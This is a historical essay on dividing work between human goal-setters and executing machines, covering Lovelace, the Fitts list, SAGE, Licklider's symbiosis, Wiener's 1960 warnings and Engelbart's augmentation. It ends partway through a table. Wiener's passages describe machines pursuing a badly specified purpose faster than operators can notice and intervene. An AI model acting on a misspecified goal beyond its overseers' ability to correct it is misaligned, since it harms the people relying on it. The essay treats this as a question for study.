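# Humans setting goals while machines execute, from man-computer symbiosis to AI services

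## What it means to divide work into goals and execution

Since 1960 engineers and computer scientists have repeatedly proposed dividing work so that people supply the purposes and the judgment and computers carry out what follows. The best-known early statement of the idea is the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's account of man-computer symbiosis. Douglas Engelbart's programme for augmenting human intellect came soon after. Later versions include decision-support systems for managers, supervisory control (a person instructs and watches a machine that runs by itself between instructions), the software agents of the 1990s, and K. Eric Drexler's picture of artificial intelligence as a growing set of services. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 divide work the same way, since a person states a task and the program works out the steps.

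The proposals differ a good deal in what they leave to the person, though they sound alike. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results. He also expected them to handle situations so improbable that nobody had written a routine for them. Human direction is a convenient name for everything people must supply while a machine works: goals, criteria, answers to its questions, decisions in unforeseen cases and evaluation of the results.

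### One task and its parts

When a warehouse that sells office paper restocks, the goal is to keep the shelves from running empty. A goal is the result a person wants, as distinct from the steps that lead to it. Full shelves tie up money and space, so the manager also needs a criterion, a test of whether a result is good enough or better than another. The criterion might be to fill 98 of every 100 orders from stock at the lowest storage cost. Planning turns the goal and criterion into steps by deciding which sizes to buy, how many cartons, from whom and when. A stock-reordering formula can do much of this for ordinary items. Execution is carrying out the planned steps, from sending the order to moving the cartons.

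Then the supplier's paper mill burns down, and no plan covers the case. Someone has to decide whether to buy more expensive paper, ration what customers get or let them wait. At the end of the quarter, someone also has to judge whether things went well, which need not be the same as checking the criterion. A warehouse can meet its 98 per cent target and still lose its best customer because of the other 2 per cent.

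"The human sets the goal" is true of every instruction in the following table.

| Part of the work | "Order 400 cartons from this supplier today" | "Order 400 cartons whenever stock falls below 150" | "Fill 98 orders in 100 from stock, as cheaply as possible" | "Look after the warehouse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the result | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Stating a criterion | Person | Person, implicitly in the two numbers | Person | Machine |
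| Planning | Person | Person, once and in advance | Machine | Machine |
| Executing | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Handling the unforeseen | Person | Person, if anyone notices | Open | Machine, unless it asks |
| Judging the outcome | Person | Person | Person, with a figure to check | Person, with no agreed test |

A manager who tells a machine to order 400 cartons has already made the decision, and the machine only carries it out. A manager who asks the machine to look after the warehouse has given it little more than a vague goal. Any quantity the machine then orders strikes some balance between storage costs and empty shelves, so if the manager doesn't specify that balance, the machine has to choose it.

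The line between goal and execution also depends on who is looking. Keeping paper in stock is the manager's goal, but to the owner it is a step toward profit, and so part of execution. Goal-setting can also continue after execution starts. After the mill fire, someone has to choose between cheap paper and full shelves at prices the manager never had in mind, and whoever chooses is revising the criterion halfway through the job.

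### Lovelace's note and the Fitts list

The division is older than the electronic computer. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace published an English translation in 1843, with long notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. The translation, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine*, opens by dividing mathematical labour into a mechanical part, which follows invariable laws, and a part that demands reasoning.

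Lovelace concluded in her last note that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." This limits the machine and requires the person to know the complete series of operations. The person need not know the answer, and nobody need have worked out the formula before. The orders may even contain branches. In her worked example, the calculation of the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions important in mathematics), the engine checks whether an intermediate result is zero and follows one of two courses. But it can change course only under conditions that somebody has specified.

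In the warehouse example, the person supplies the goal, the criterion, the plan and the list of exceptions. Lovelace expected reliability in return. She reported that of about 295 coefficients astronomers had calculated for irregularities in the moon's motion, only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount. In 1960, Licklider found that the burden on the person had changed little. If a case arose that the programmer had not foreseen, the whole process stopped until someone extended the program.

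By the middle of the twentieth century, machines could do enough that engineers had to choose which jobs to give them. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) addressed this choice for air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote the report for the US Air Navigation Development Board, and one of them, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, edited it. Its best-known page is now the Fitts list, eleven statements about whether humans or machines are better at particular tasks.

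Humans were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, forcefully and smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

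The list does not include goal-setting. Its eleven statements compare how well people and machines perform tasks, and wanting a result is not a task at which a machine could outperform a person. Such a comparison can help a designer decide whether a person or a machine should recognize an aircraft on a screen, but not whose purposes the system should serve. The list is also provisional, because Henneman and colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and conceded that they could not foresee what engineers might build. They added that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion.

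The psychologists were firmer in their distrust of one arrangement, in which equipment does everything and a person watches for trouble. It was one of four possible roles for the operator, an early version of what engineers would later call levels of automation. Long inactivity makes people bored and inattentive, and an operator who has to take over in an emergency needs to know the state of the traffic at that moment and shortly before. Their working principle was that machines should in general monitor people, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with men expediting the trains and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. The chairman of the sponsoring committee warned in his foreword that not every reader would accept this view of human monitors, and he called for research to settle the question.

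De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collected later criticism of the list. It leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, learning and the organization around the operator, and it does not allow for a function that passes back and forth between person and machine. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected more radically that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because handing a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou still defended the list as a rough theory of what designers do, which is to automate a function once a machine surpasses the person at it. That is plausible as a description, but Dekker and Woods have a point about the work left to the person. A clerk who no longer places orders will gradually lose track of which suppliers deliver late,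 which he needs to know on the day of the mill fire. The 1951 group had noticed that pilots may similarly lose skill at manual control if they rely too much on the autopilot.

### SAGE: the division at work

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force's SAGE system (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) combined the work of people and computers on a continental scale to detect bombers and direct weapons against them. According to *The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, the company that took over the systems engineering, the project began in 1951, cost more than the Manhattan Project and had 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres at full deployment. *SAGE*, a 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who worked on the project, describes a direction centre as having a computing system with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, a second computer on standby, and over a hundred officers and airmen, most of them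 at consoles.

Radar data on an aircraft approaching the coast reached the computer over telephone lines. The computer converted the reports of many radars to a single frame of reference and calculated the aircraft's position and velocity. It also held the flight plans that pilots had to file. IBM's manual *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) explains that the programs continuously matched these plans with radar returns, counted each deviation from the assigned course and notified the staff every time. Aircraft with the right equipment identified themselves by an automatic signal. When the automatic checks left doubt, an operator had to identify the object. He could request information about it on his screen and assign it an identification number with a light gun, a hand-held pointing device. One survives on a console in the Computer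 History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

If the aircraft seemed hostile, people chose which weapon to use against it. The computer then guided the interceptor through the middle part of its flight and helped it return to base. It also kept the displays up to date and passed the track to the neighbouring centre if the target left the sector.

Everett and colleagues gave three reasons for having the operators. People could recognize certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the day, they could pass on messages by telephone or radio and, most important, they could make tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. These reasons clearly resemble the Fitts list. Everett and colleagues argued only from people's skill at the task, and did not claim that a person should hold the decision to fire however good the machines became.

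SAGE only loosely fits the formula of human goals and machine execution. The goal, protecting the population, industry and retaliatory forces, came down a chain of command from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Programmers had done much of the planning long before any aircraft appeared, by writing a program of 75,000 instructions. Most people at the consoles gave the computer orders and also did the parts of its work that it did badly. Everett and colleagues wrote of personnel who "both assist and direct" operations. People also did some of the execution, since pilots flew under guidance that the computer had calculated. The computer could also reject an operator's keyboard action and display the reason, which comes close to the machine monitor that Henneman and colleagues had wanted.

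Licklider mentioned that SAGE already suggested courses of action, but he was less enthusiastic about "semi-automatic" systems in general. He wrote that they had started out to be fully automatic and fallen short, and that their operators mainly did the work nobody had found feasible to automate. He named no system in that passage, but SAGE stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

The surviving accounts of SAGE come largely from the people who built it, and no bomber attack ever tested it. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how the designers meant to divide the work, but not of how well that division would have held up in a war. The hardware was dependable, with uptime above 99.97 per cent according to the Computer History Museum. The largest unforeseen event was the shift of the principal threat from aircraft to missiles, which no operator could correct for from his console.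 That shift had already happened when SAGE became fully operational in 1963.

### The questions to put to each case

People can give a machine its goal as a complete procedure (as with Lovelace's engine), a figure to reach, or a sentence in ordinary language. The less detailed the instructions, the more planning the machine must do. SAGE received most of its direction as a program and the rest through keyboards that could enter 25 to 100 bits at a time.

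How often the machine needs a person matters as much, though it is rarely part of slogans about human goals. A person is in charge of a warehouse program whether it requires one decision a month or one on every order, but only the monthly schedule leaves that person free to do anything else. SAGE, for example, needed a roomful of people on duty around the clock.

Ways of dividing work also differ in who handles unforeseen events. The machine may stop and wait, as Licklider's contemporaries found; a person may stand by to improvise; or the machine may improvise by itself. Someone must then judge the outcome, and that judgment depends on the information they have. SAGE operators saw a picture that the computer had already filtered and summarized, so they relied partly on the computer's work to judge that work.

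The proposals also differ on how long the division would last. Lovelace set no end date. Henneman and colleagues, like the SAGE engineers, tied the human share of the work to the machines of their own day. Licklider put a time limit even on goal-setting, which seems the most permanent part of that share. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years."

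## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis, 1960

When Licklider wrote that humans would set the goals only for a limited time, he was an experimental psychologist who had come to computers through research on hearing. He had worked on air defence at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and in 1957 he joined Bolt Beranek and Newman, a small acoustic consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he learned to program. In the memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, his MIT colleague Robert Fano traces the idea of symbiosis partly to Licklider's frustration with building scientific models on the machines then available.

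Computers in 1960 required a user to formulate a problem completely, hand it to a programmer and wait. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would formulate his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle would be long over by the time he received the result, twenty feet of printed numbers suggesting a tactic that he should then simulate.

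Licklider wanted computers to help people think quickly enough to keep pace with events, and to help with problems that nobody had yet managed to formulate. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré on the difficulty of knowing what the question is. Licklider conceded that a user who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need symbiosis. But he thought people would solve many problems faster by guided trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in their reasoning as they went. Users could therefore start before they knew exactly what they wanted the computer to do, which was impossible with Lovelace's engine because it needed complete instructions first.

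### The 85 per cent

Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, like those industrial engineers made of factory work, and found none. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to make one, with himself as the only subject. He soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned. The rough results still gave him pause, because he had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know.

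Licklider spent hours plotting graphs and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, though he saw the relations at once when a graph was finished. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he needed several hours of calculation to make their results comparable. He then learned what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had often chosen what to work on based on whether the clerical work was feasible.

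Licklider knew that one subject was an inadequate sample. He wrote of the chance that his pattern was typical, "I hope it is not, but I fear it is." Fano described the exercise more favorably than Licklider did, calling it detailed and lengthy. The measurements also may not have been independent of Licklider's proposed solution, since he was working on both in the same summer. The historian Chigusa Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, describes a manuscript dated 20 August 1957 in which he already proposed a "man-machine system for thinking".

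The record supports only the claim that at least one experimental scientist, working with paper and an assistant, spent most of his time on preparation, much of it plotting and calculating that a machine could do faster. It doesn't show how other people spent their time, or how much time a computer would have saved Licklider. If exactly 85 per cent of his time went on preparation, a machine that did all of it instantly would let him get through less than seven times as much work (1 ÷ 0.15), and one that did it ten times faster would allow a little over four times as much. Even these estimates are generous, because part of the 85 per cent went on telling an assistant what to do, and a computer also needs instructions. Someone also had to choose a common measure before converting the six experiments to it. However, a scientist freed from clerical limits might take on problems he would never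 have attempted, a benefit that counting the hours saved would leave out.

Faster preparation also means that a person has to step in more often. An hour of Licklider's work in 1957 contained about 9 minutes of thinking and 51 of preparation. If the preparation shrinks to 5 minutes, thinking takes up 9 of every 14 minutes. The person then spends most of the time making decisions, with hardly any plotting in between as a rest.

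### Who does what

Licklider expected human and computer contributions to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. Where they could be separated, people would do more than set goals and criteria and judge results. They would also supply the motivations, ask questions, think of mechanisms and models, and remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947 and roughly which journals might have published it. Licklider called these contributions "approximate and fallible, but leading".

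The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, simulate mechanisms, plot graphs and answer questions. It would also make elementary assessments of proposed courses of action wherever there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it profitably could, though with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

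The comparison of the six speech experiments shows how this might have gone. Licklider guesses that the results agree once the noise is measured the same way in all of them, and indicates roughly which data he means. The computer finds the records, shows them to him for approval, converts the figures and plots the curves, perhaps in several versions if he isn't sure which he wants. He notices that one curve doesn't fit with the others and asks about it. The exchange takes minutes, and he intervenes at every step.

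Licklider left improbable situations to people, and he pointed out that the probabilities of these situations often add up to far too much to neglect. A warehouse might face a thousand different mishaps, each with a chance of one in ten thousand on any given day. If they are independent, at least one of them will happen on roughly one day in ten. Writing a routine for each would be absurd, but with no way to handle any of them, the warehouse would stop about three times a month. Relying on a person works well if the program halts, because the halt alerts someone. But if a routine seems to fit the case and doesn't, the program will carry on, and Licklider did not discuss how the person would find out.

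Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. The first was what J. D. North of Boulton Paul Aircraft had called "mechanically extended man", in which the operator supplies the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion, and the machine extends his arm or eye. Licklider objected that such a system contains only one organism, and everything else is there to help it. A mechanical extension also does not help its user work out what the problem is. His own model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food.

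The second was the semi-automatic system, in which the people who remain are there mostly to help the machine. Licklider had criticized SAGE by name for this in a 1958 report to the Air Force, which Kita quotes.

People in a symbiosis also handle leftover tasks, since they fill the gaps in the program. But because they have chosen the hypothesis and followed the work from step to step, they know what the computer was attempting when it stopped. An operator who has only the tasks the designers could not automate has much less to go on, a difficulty that Lisanne Bainbridge made famous in 1983. Licklider's partnership avoids it by keeping the person constantly occupied, which is expensive. According to Kita, the 1957 manuscript also listed people besides the thinkers, including programmers, maintenance staff and "impedance matchers", who helped the thinkers operate the equipment.

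### Courses and goals

Licklider thought the difference between human languages and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Instructions to a computer specified a course, meaning the individual steps and their order. An intelligent person was instead given a goal, along with a stated or implied reason to act and a criterion for knowing when the task was done.

Licklider's example was a journey from Boston to Los Angeles. Nobody plans every detail of the route before setting out. Licklider, borrowing an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, wrote that travellers continually try to reduce the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". This method requires a way to measure how far away the goal still is and the freedom to choose the next step accordingly. It works only as well as the measure does, because a traveller who looks only at the remaining distance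 may end up at the rim of a canyon.

Licklider saw two paths toward instructing computers in this way. The first was programs that solve problems on their own, including hill-climbing programs, which try small changes and keep those that improve a score. He expected computers would eventually devise and simplify their own procedures for reaching stated goals, within loose limits set by strategies people gave them. He wrote that this work had so far achieved only a "demonstration in principle".

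The second path was to give the user ready-made subroutines that he could call by name and combine on the spot, much as a speaker combines words and phrases. Licklider considered this approach simpler and likely to be ready sooner. He thought it was relatively neglected because such a language would be of little use on existing computers, which could not respond to it meaningfully.

Licklider presented both paths as ways of specifying goals, but they divide the work differently. On the first, a warehouse manager ordering stock must state the goal and the criterion, because the program uses them to choose its steps. He can then leave it to run. He gives nearly all his direction at the start, when he knows least about how the job will turn out. On the second path, he has subroutines called "forecast demand", "compare suppliers" and "draft order". He runs the forecast, looks at the result, changes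 an assumption and then compares suppliers. He plans one step at a time and never has to tell the computer his goal or what a good result would be. This takes much more direction, given often and in small pieces, but a mistake in any piece is soon visible.

### An interim of 10 years, or 500

Licklider thought machines might in time outdo the human brain in most of the functions people then considered exclusively human, so he did not regard symbiosis as "the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems. He noted that Herbert Gelernter's program for an IBM 704 already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He preferred to concede the distant future to machines rather than argue with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. But he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the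 main intellectual advances.

For the length of the interim he turned to a study group on Air Force research, which had estimated that machines would not do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance by themselves until 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added. (Herbert Simon, whose programs Licklider cited, expected at about the same time that machines would be technically able to do any job in an organization within a generation.)

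The Air Force estimate was hardly independent of Licklider. Kita found that in a November 1958 report to the Air Force, on behalf of a committee on the roles of men in its future systems, Licklider himself had argued that artificial intelligence would need 10 to 20 years to reach the point in question. He also stood to gain from a long interim. By 1961 symbiosis was competing with artificial intelligence and bionics (engineering modelled on living things) for Air Force attention, and he presented it as the most practical of the three.

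Licklider's argument doesn't depend much on when machines could work alone, however. If symbiosis took five years to build, ten years of use might well justify the effort, and 500 certainly would. The effort would have been wasted only if machines had succeeded at working alone very early. Licklider also funded both approaches once he had money to spend. In October 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Of the first nine organizations he funded, by Kita's count, eight did work related to time-sharing, in which many users share one computer at once, and four received money for artificial intelligence.

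Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in the post, was less patient with the interim. In a passage that Kita quotes, he considered a semi-automated laboratory in which a mathematician could prove theorems he could not manage alone. Sutherland asked what would become of the laboratory if someone then built a machine that proved new theorems by itself, and answered, "It's useless." This is a fair objection to the part of the laboratory that helps with proofs, but a mathematician might still want a computer's help in choosing which theorems are worth proving. Licklider could not have relied on this reply indefinitely, since by writing "at least in the early years" he allowed that machines might also come to choose the goals.

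The five-year estimate for construction proved optimistic. In 1968 Licklider returned to the subject in *The Computer as a Communication Device*, written with Robert Taylor, by then the third director of the office. Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprints it with the 1960 paper. Licklider and Taylor counted perhaps half a dozen communities of people who worked interactively with shared computers, and put the membership of the leading ones at about a thousand. Those users were still preparing for the fast, smooth interaction that an effective partnership required.

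### Wiener's warning

Licklider knew Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Fano recalled that after the war Licklider took part regularly in the weekly gatherings Wiener led in Cambridge. Wiener presented his view of automation in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960. The two men's papers fit together well, but they are unlikely to be replies to each other, because the editors of Licklider's journal received his manuscript on 13 January 1960.

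Licklider and Wiener both started from the fact that a computer works much faster than a person. Licklider saw this chiefly as a problem of expense, because a large computer cost too much to sit idle while one person thought. He proposed time-sharing, so that the machine could serve other users in the meantime. This assumes that the machine waits for the person, but in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener considered machines that do not wait.

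Wiener mainly used the example of checkers-playing programs. A simple program scores each possible move by adding weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and adjusts the weights to those that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer, who by then no longer understood many of the steps by which it chose its moves. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but worried that they would do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless.

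Control depends on information as well as on the power to act. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The operator may likewise have a switch within reach and not know until too late that he should use it. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A more serious example was a machine trained on war games to manage a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted,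 the machine might win on points, but the country might not survive.

His condition for keeping control can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

Symbiosis greatly shortens the time a person takes to notice a problem and act on it. A good display helps with noticing, and a light pen or a spoken command helps with acting. Licklider's approach would have kept the bottle factory safe, since anyone who looked at the stock every month would have seen the bottles piling up with ample time to stop the line. Understanding is harder to speed up. Licklider warned against counting on more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. Suppose that a computer proposes a new plan every ten seconds and a commander needs a minute to judge one. He can judge only one plan in six. If the computer waits for him, the enemy may act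 first. If it goes ahead, it carries out the other five plans without anyone having judged them. Closer coupling between the commander and the computer cannot remove that choice, and a faster computer makes it worse because he can judge an even smaller share of the plans.

Wiener advised getting the purpose right beforehand, but this is hard to do because, as Licklider observed, people often don't know what the question is until they have tried some answers. They can find out by trial and error at the console when working on a design problem, but they may not get a second trial in a war that lasts ten minutes. Neither Wiener nor Licklider offered a procedure for making sure the purpose is right.

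Wiener had little evidence for his argument. Apart from checkers and chess, he relied on hypothetical cases and on stories about magic that follows orders literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. He also claimed that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, a strong claim to base on a program that could beat its maker at checkers. The programmer had still fixed the rules, the factors the program could weigh and what counted as winning, and could switch it off between moves. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, referred in his commentary *The Future of Automatic Machinery* to Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation". But the bottle factory could go wrong without any learning, if its criterion were badly chosen and its owner found out too late.

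Wiener also objected to the idea of an intelligent machine that merely carries out orders. People want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, and he thought these wishes contradict each other. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have ended up running his Roman master's affairs. A machine need not share a slave's interest in getting his own way, but anyone who delegates still faces a real difficulty, because they know less about what has been decided when the servant can decide more without them.

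### OLIVER

Eight years later, in 1968, Licklider and Taylor published a paper mostly about people thinking together through a network. They kept to the spirit of symbiosis, expecting programs to supplement their users' abilities and not compete with them. But they also described a servant for each user, called an OLIVER, or "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder". A very important part of each person's dealings with the network would pass through it. The name honoured Oliver Selfridge, who originated the idea and who, as Kita mentions, had once been Wiener's assistant.

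An OLIVER would be a collection of programs and data that acted on behalf of its "principal". It would handle many minor matters that did not need his attention and protect him from the demands of other people. At his command, it would take notes on what he did, what he read, what he bought and where. It would record who his friends and acquaintances were, whose opinion mattered to him, what he would do for whom and with what priority, and who could see which of his files. It would also contain his organization's rules on confidential information and the government's rules on classified material. Some parts would be the same for everyone, some he would write himself or have made for him, and some would develop through "learning" in his service.

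An OLIVER needs much less of a person's time than symbiosis does. In 1960 the user gave direction at every turn, and the computer worked between his decisions. An OLIVER's principal gives standing instructions and then does something else, leaving the machine to make some of the decisions. Licklider's user of 1960 also judged each result himself, whereas an OLIVER would sort its principal's requests and messages by a stored description of his "value structure", drawn partly from notes on his past behaviour. A man's purchases and reading may be a poor guide to what he wants, especially if he has just changed his mind. Wiener's condition then applies in everyday life, even at ordinary office speed, because the principal cannot correct a decision he doesn't know about.

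This would matter little for most of what Licklider and Taylor had in mind, since a message that an OLIVER puts at the bottom of the pile can be answered next week. But if an OLIVER with access to files released a classified document to the wrong person, no later instruction could undo the release. A principal would also find it hard to judge how well his OLIVER screened his messages, because he would see only the ones it let through.

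Licklider and Taylor were speculating about a program that did not yet exist. They wrote that an OLIVER "is, or will be when there is one" such a program, and they could not report on using one. They did not say how the principal would review its decisions or when it should interrupt him. They also did not say what it should do with a request that fitted none of his priorities, which a human secretary would ask him about.

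## Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect, 1962 to 1968

Douglas Engelbart also wanted a computer that responded to a person from minute to minute, but he planned to change both the machine and the way people worked. He was an electrical engineer who had joined the Stanford Research Institute in California in 1957. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart (1962) credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using modern computers this way. Engelbart wanted to help people get better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He had in mind diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers, whose problems might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

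Engelbart doubted that a lack of intelligence held these people back. They relied on words, tools and working habits that had developed without much design, and he thought engineers could redesign them all together.

### The person and his equipment as one system

Engelbart wanted to improve what he called the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language covers the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Methodology covers the procedures and strategies they use to organize their work toward a goal, and training gives them the skill to use the other three.

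A warehouse manager, for example, has a stock ledger (an artifact), the concept of a reorder level (language), a routine of counting the shelves every Friday (methodology) and some years of practice. A better ledger helps him little unless he also changes the Friday count. Engelbart therefore credited the capability to the whole system. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" only in the sense that the manager behaves more intelligently with his ledger than without it, though his native intelligence is the same.

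Everything such a system does consists of smaller processes, and those of smaller ones still. Engelbart's example was writing a memo, which involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Some processes take place entirely within the person, such as planning a short memo. Artifacts perform others without human intervention, as when the linkage in a typewriter carries a keystroke to the paper. Most are composites of the two. Even planning becomes a composite process once the memo is long enough for the writer to need notes.

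Someone also has to decide which process comes next and supervise it. Engelbart compared this executive work to a chain of contractors, each of whom makes a plan, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and checks their results. Only those at the bottom do production work. In intellectual work, one person has to play all the contractors and also do much of the work at the bottom. So besides setting goals, Engelbart's human also acted as policy maker, supervisor, scheduler, specialist, clerk and janitor. Licklider had divided the functions more neatly between person and computer.

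Engelbart considered the executive work necessary but a burden, because people who are supervising themselves have less thought left for the problem. The burden grows when they work by trial and error, since every change of plan requires new specifications all the way down the chain. Engelbart expected significant gains even if a computer helped only with this part, because people could then spend more time on the work itself. This almost reverses the formula of humans setting goals while machines execute, since the machine helps with the directing so that the person can do more of the executing. Engelbart did, however, expect computers to help with both.

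### How a small change spreads

To show how the levels depend on each other, Engelbart imagined a new writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that adds hidden codes to the letters it prints and has a stylus that reads them. When the user sweeps the stylus along a line of an old draft, the machine types the line again. Copying is low in the hierarchy, but the writer can now quickly put together a new draft from pieces of old ones. He can therefore write down his thoughts in any order and sort them later, which lets him follow a more complicated line of thought. He may also start keeping special files that feed into whatever he is writing, which would have been too much trouble before.

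Changes also spread downward. A writer could always have numbered his paragraphs but may have had no reason to until he had files that referred to them.

Suppose that moving a paragraph of a memo to a better place takes ten minutes of retyping, and the writer thinks the improvement is worth only five. He leaves the paragraph where it is. If a new machine lets him move it in ten seconds, he moves it and makes 20 similar changes that he would also have skipped. The 21 changes add three and a half minutes to his work and improve the memo.

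The example shows that a small change can reorganize the levels above it, but not that it will improve them. A writer who can move paragraphs freely may waste time rearranging them. Engelbart conceded that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system and called for experiments.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart ran one small experiment for the 1962 report. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed that the ways people handle symbols outside their heads, such as writing, affect their language and their ability to think. He found it easier to try a worse tool than a better one, so he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it.

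*Augmenting Human Intellect* reports that the test sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization," took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger with the brick cut the time to 42 seconds, but the sentence then ran onto another sheet. For a seven-word sentence, these times amount to 60 words a minute for the typewriter, 21 for ordinary handwriting, and between 6 and 10 for the brick.

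Engelbart asked what civilization would be like if the brick had been the only way to write. He thought that businesses and governments would have kept records very differently, and that the effort of writing out calculations and long arguments would have discouraged many people from trying new ideas. In *Writing Bricks*, Roach (2024) quotes his later explanation that it is "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do. If so, people have no reason to treat the present speed as a limit.

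The times show only that a brick slows down writing. Engelbart reported one short sentence, did not give the number of writers and measured nothing about their thinking. He claimed only a little intuitive support for his hypothesis. It is also risky to infer the benefits of a better tool from the harm done by a worse one. At six words a minute, a writer is limited by how fast his hand moves, but at 60 he may well be limited by how fast he thinks of what to write, which a faster keyboard won't change. This objection is weaker against the imaginary writing machine, whose main benefit was that it made text easy to rearrange.

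In *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974), Nelson called the brick "a beautiful example" and observed that Engelbart could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself. Engelbart left the brick out of the shorter version of the report, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), where he asked readers to imagine a pocket device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and to consider how it would change their vocabulary and education.

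### The architect and his clerk

Engelbart opened the 1962 report with a story about an architect designing a building on a steep hillside. The architect works at a screen about three feet on a side, with a pointer and a small keyboard, and the computer is his "clerk". He has already thought of several layouts, and someone has entered the survey data.

| What the architect decides or does | What the clerk does |
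|---|---|
| Asks to see the site | Draws the hillside in perspective, with the road, the trees that will stay and the utility connections |
| Points to two places | Displays the distance and elevation between them |
| Enters a reference line | Shows the excavation as it takes shape and changes |
| Switches to a plan view and studies it for a few minutes | Redraws the site from above |
| Lists matters to study later | Displays each item for him to check and keeps the list |
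| Specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, eight feet high | Adds them to the picture |
| Examines the structure, adjusts it and asks for handbook or catalogue data | Redraws the structure and finds the data |
| Revises his lists of specifications and considerations | Stores the lists and the links between them |
| Adds planes and curved surfaces, moves the building about five feet and judges that its form suits the site, the materials and the purpose | Redraws the building after each change |
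| Chooses fixtures and looks at them in a room | Shows the room, a slice through the interior or the view from the road |
| Checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers | Computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings |
| Supplies a list of occupants and their daily routines, and follows each person through the building | Shows the building along each route, so that he can check doors and lighting |
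| Asks for all the routines together | Finds where people may crowd and estimates the heaviest load on the utilities |

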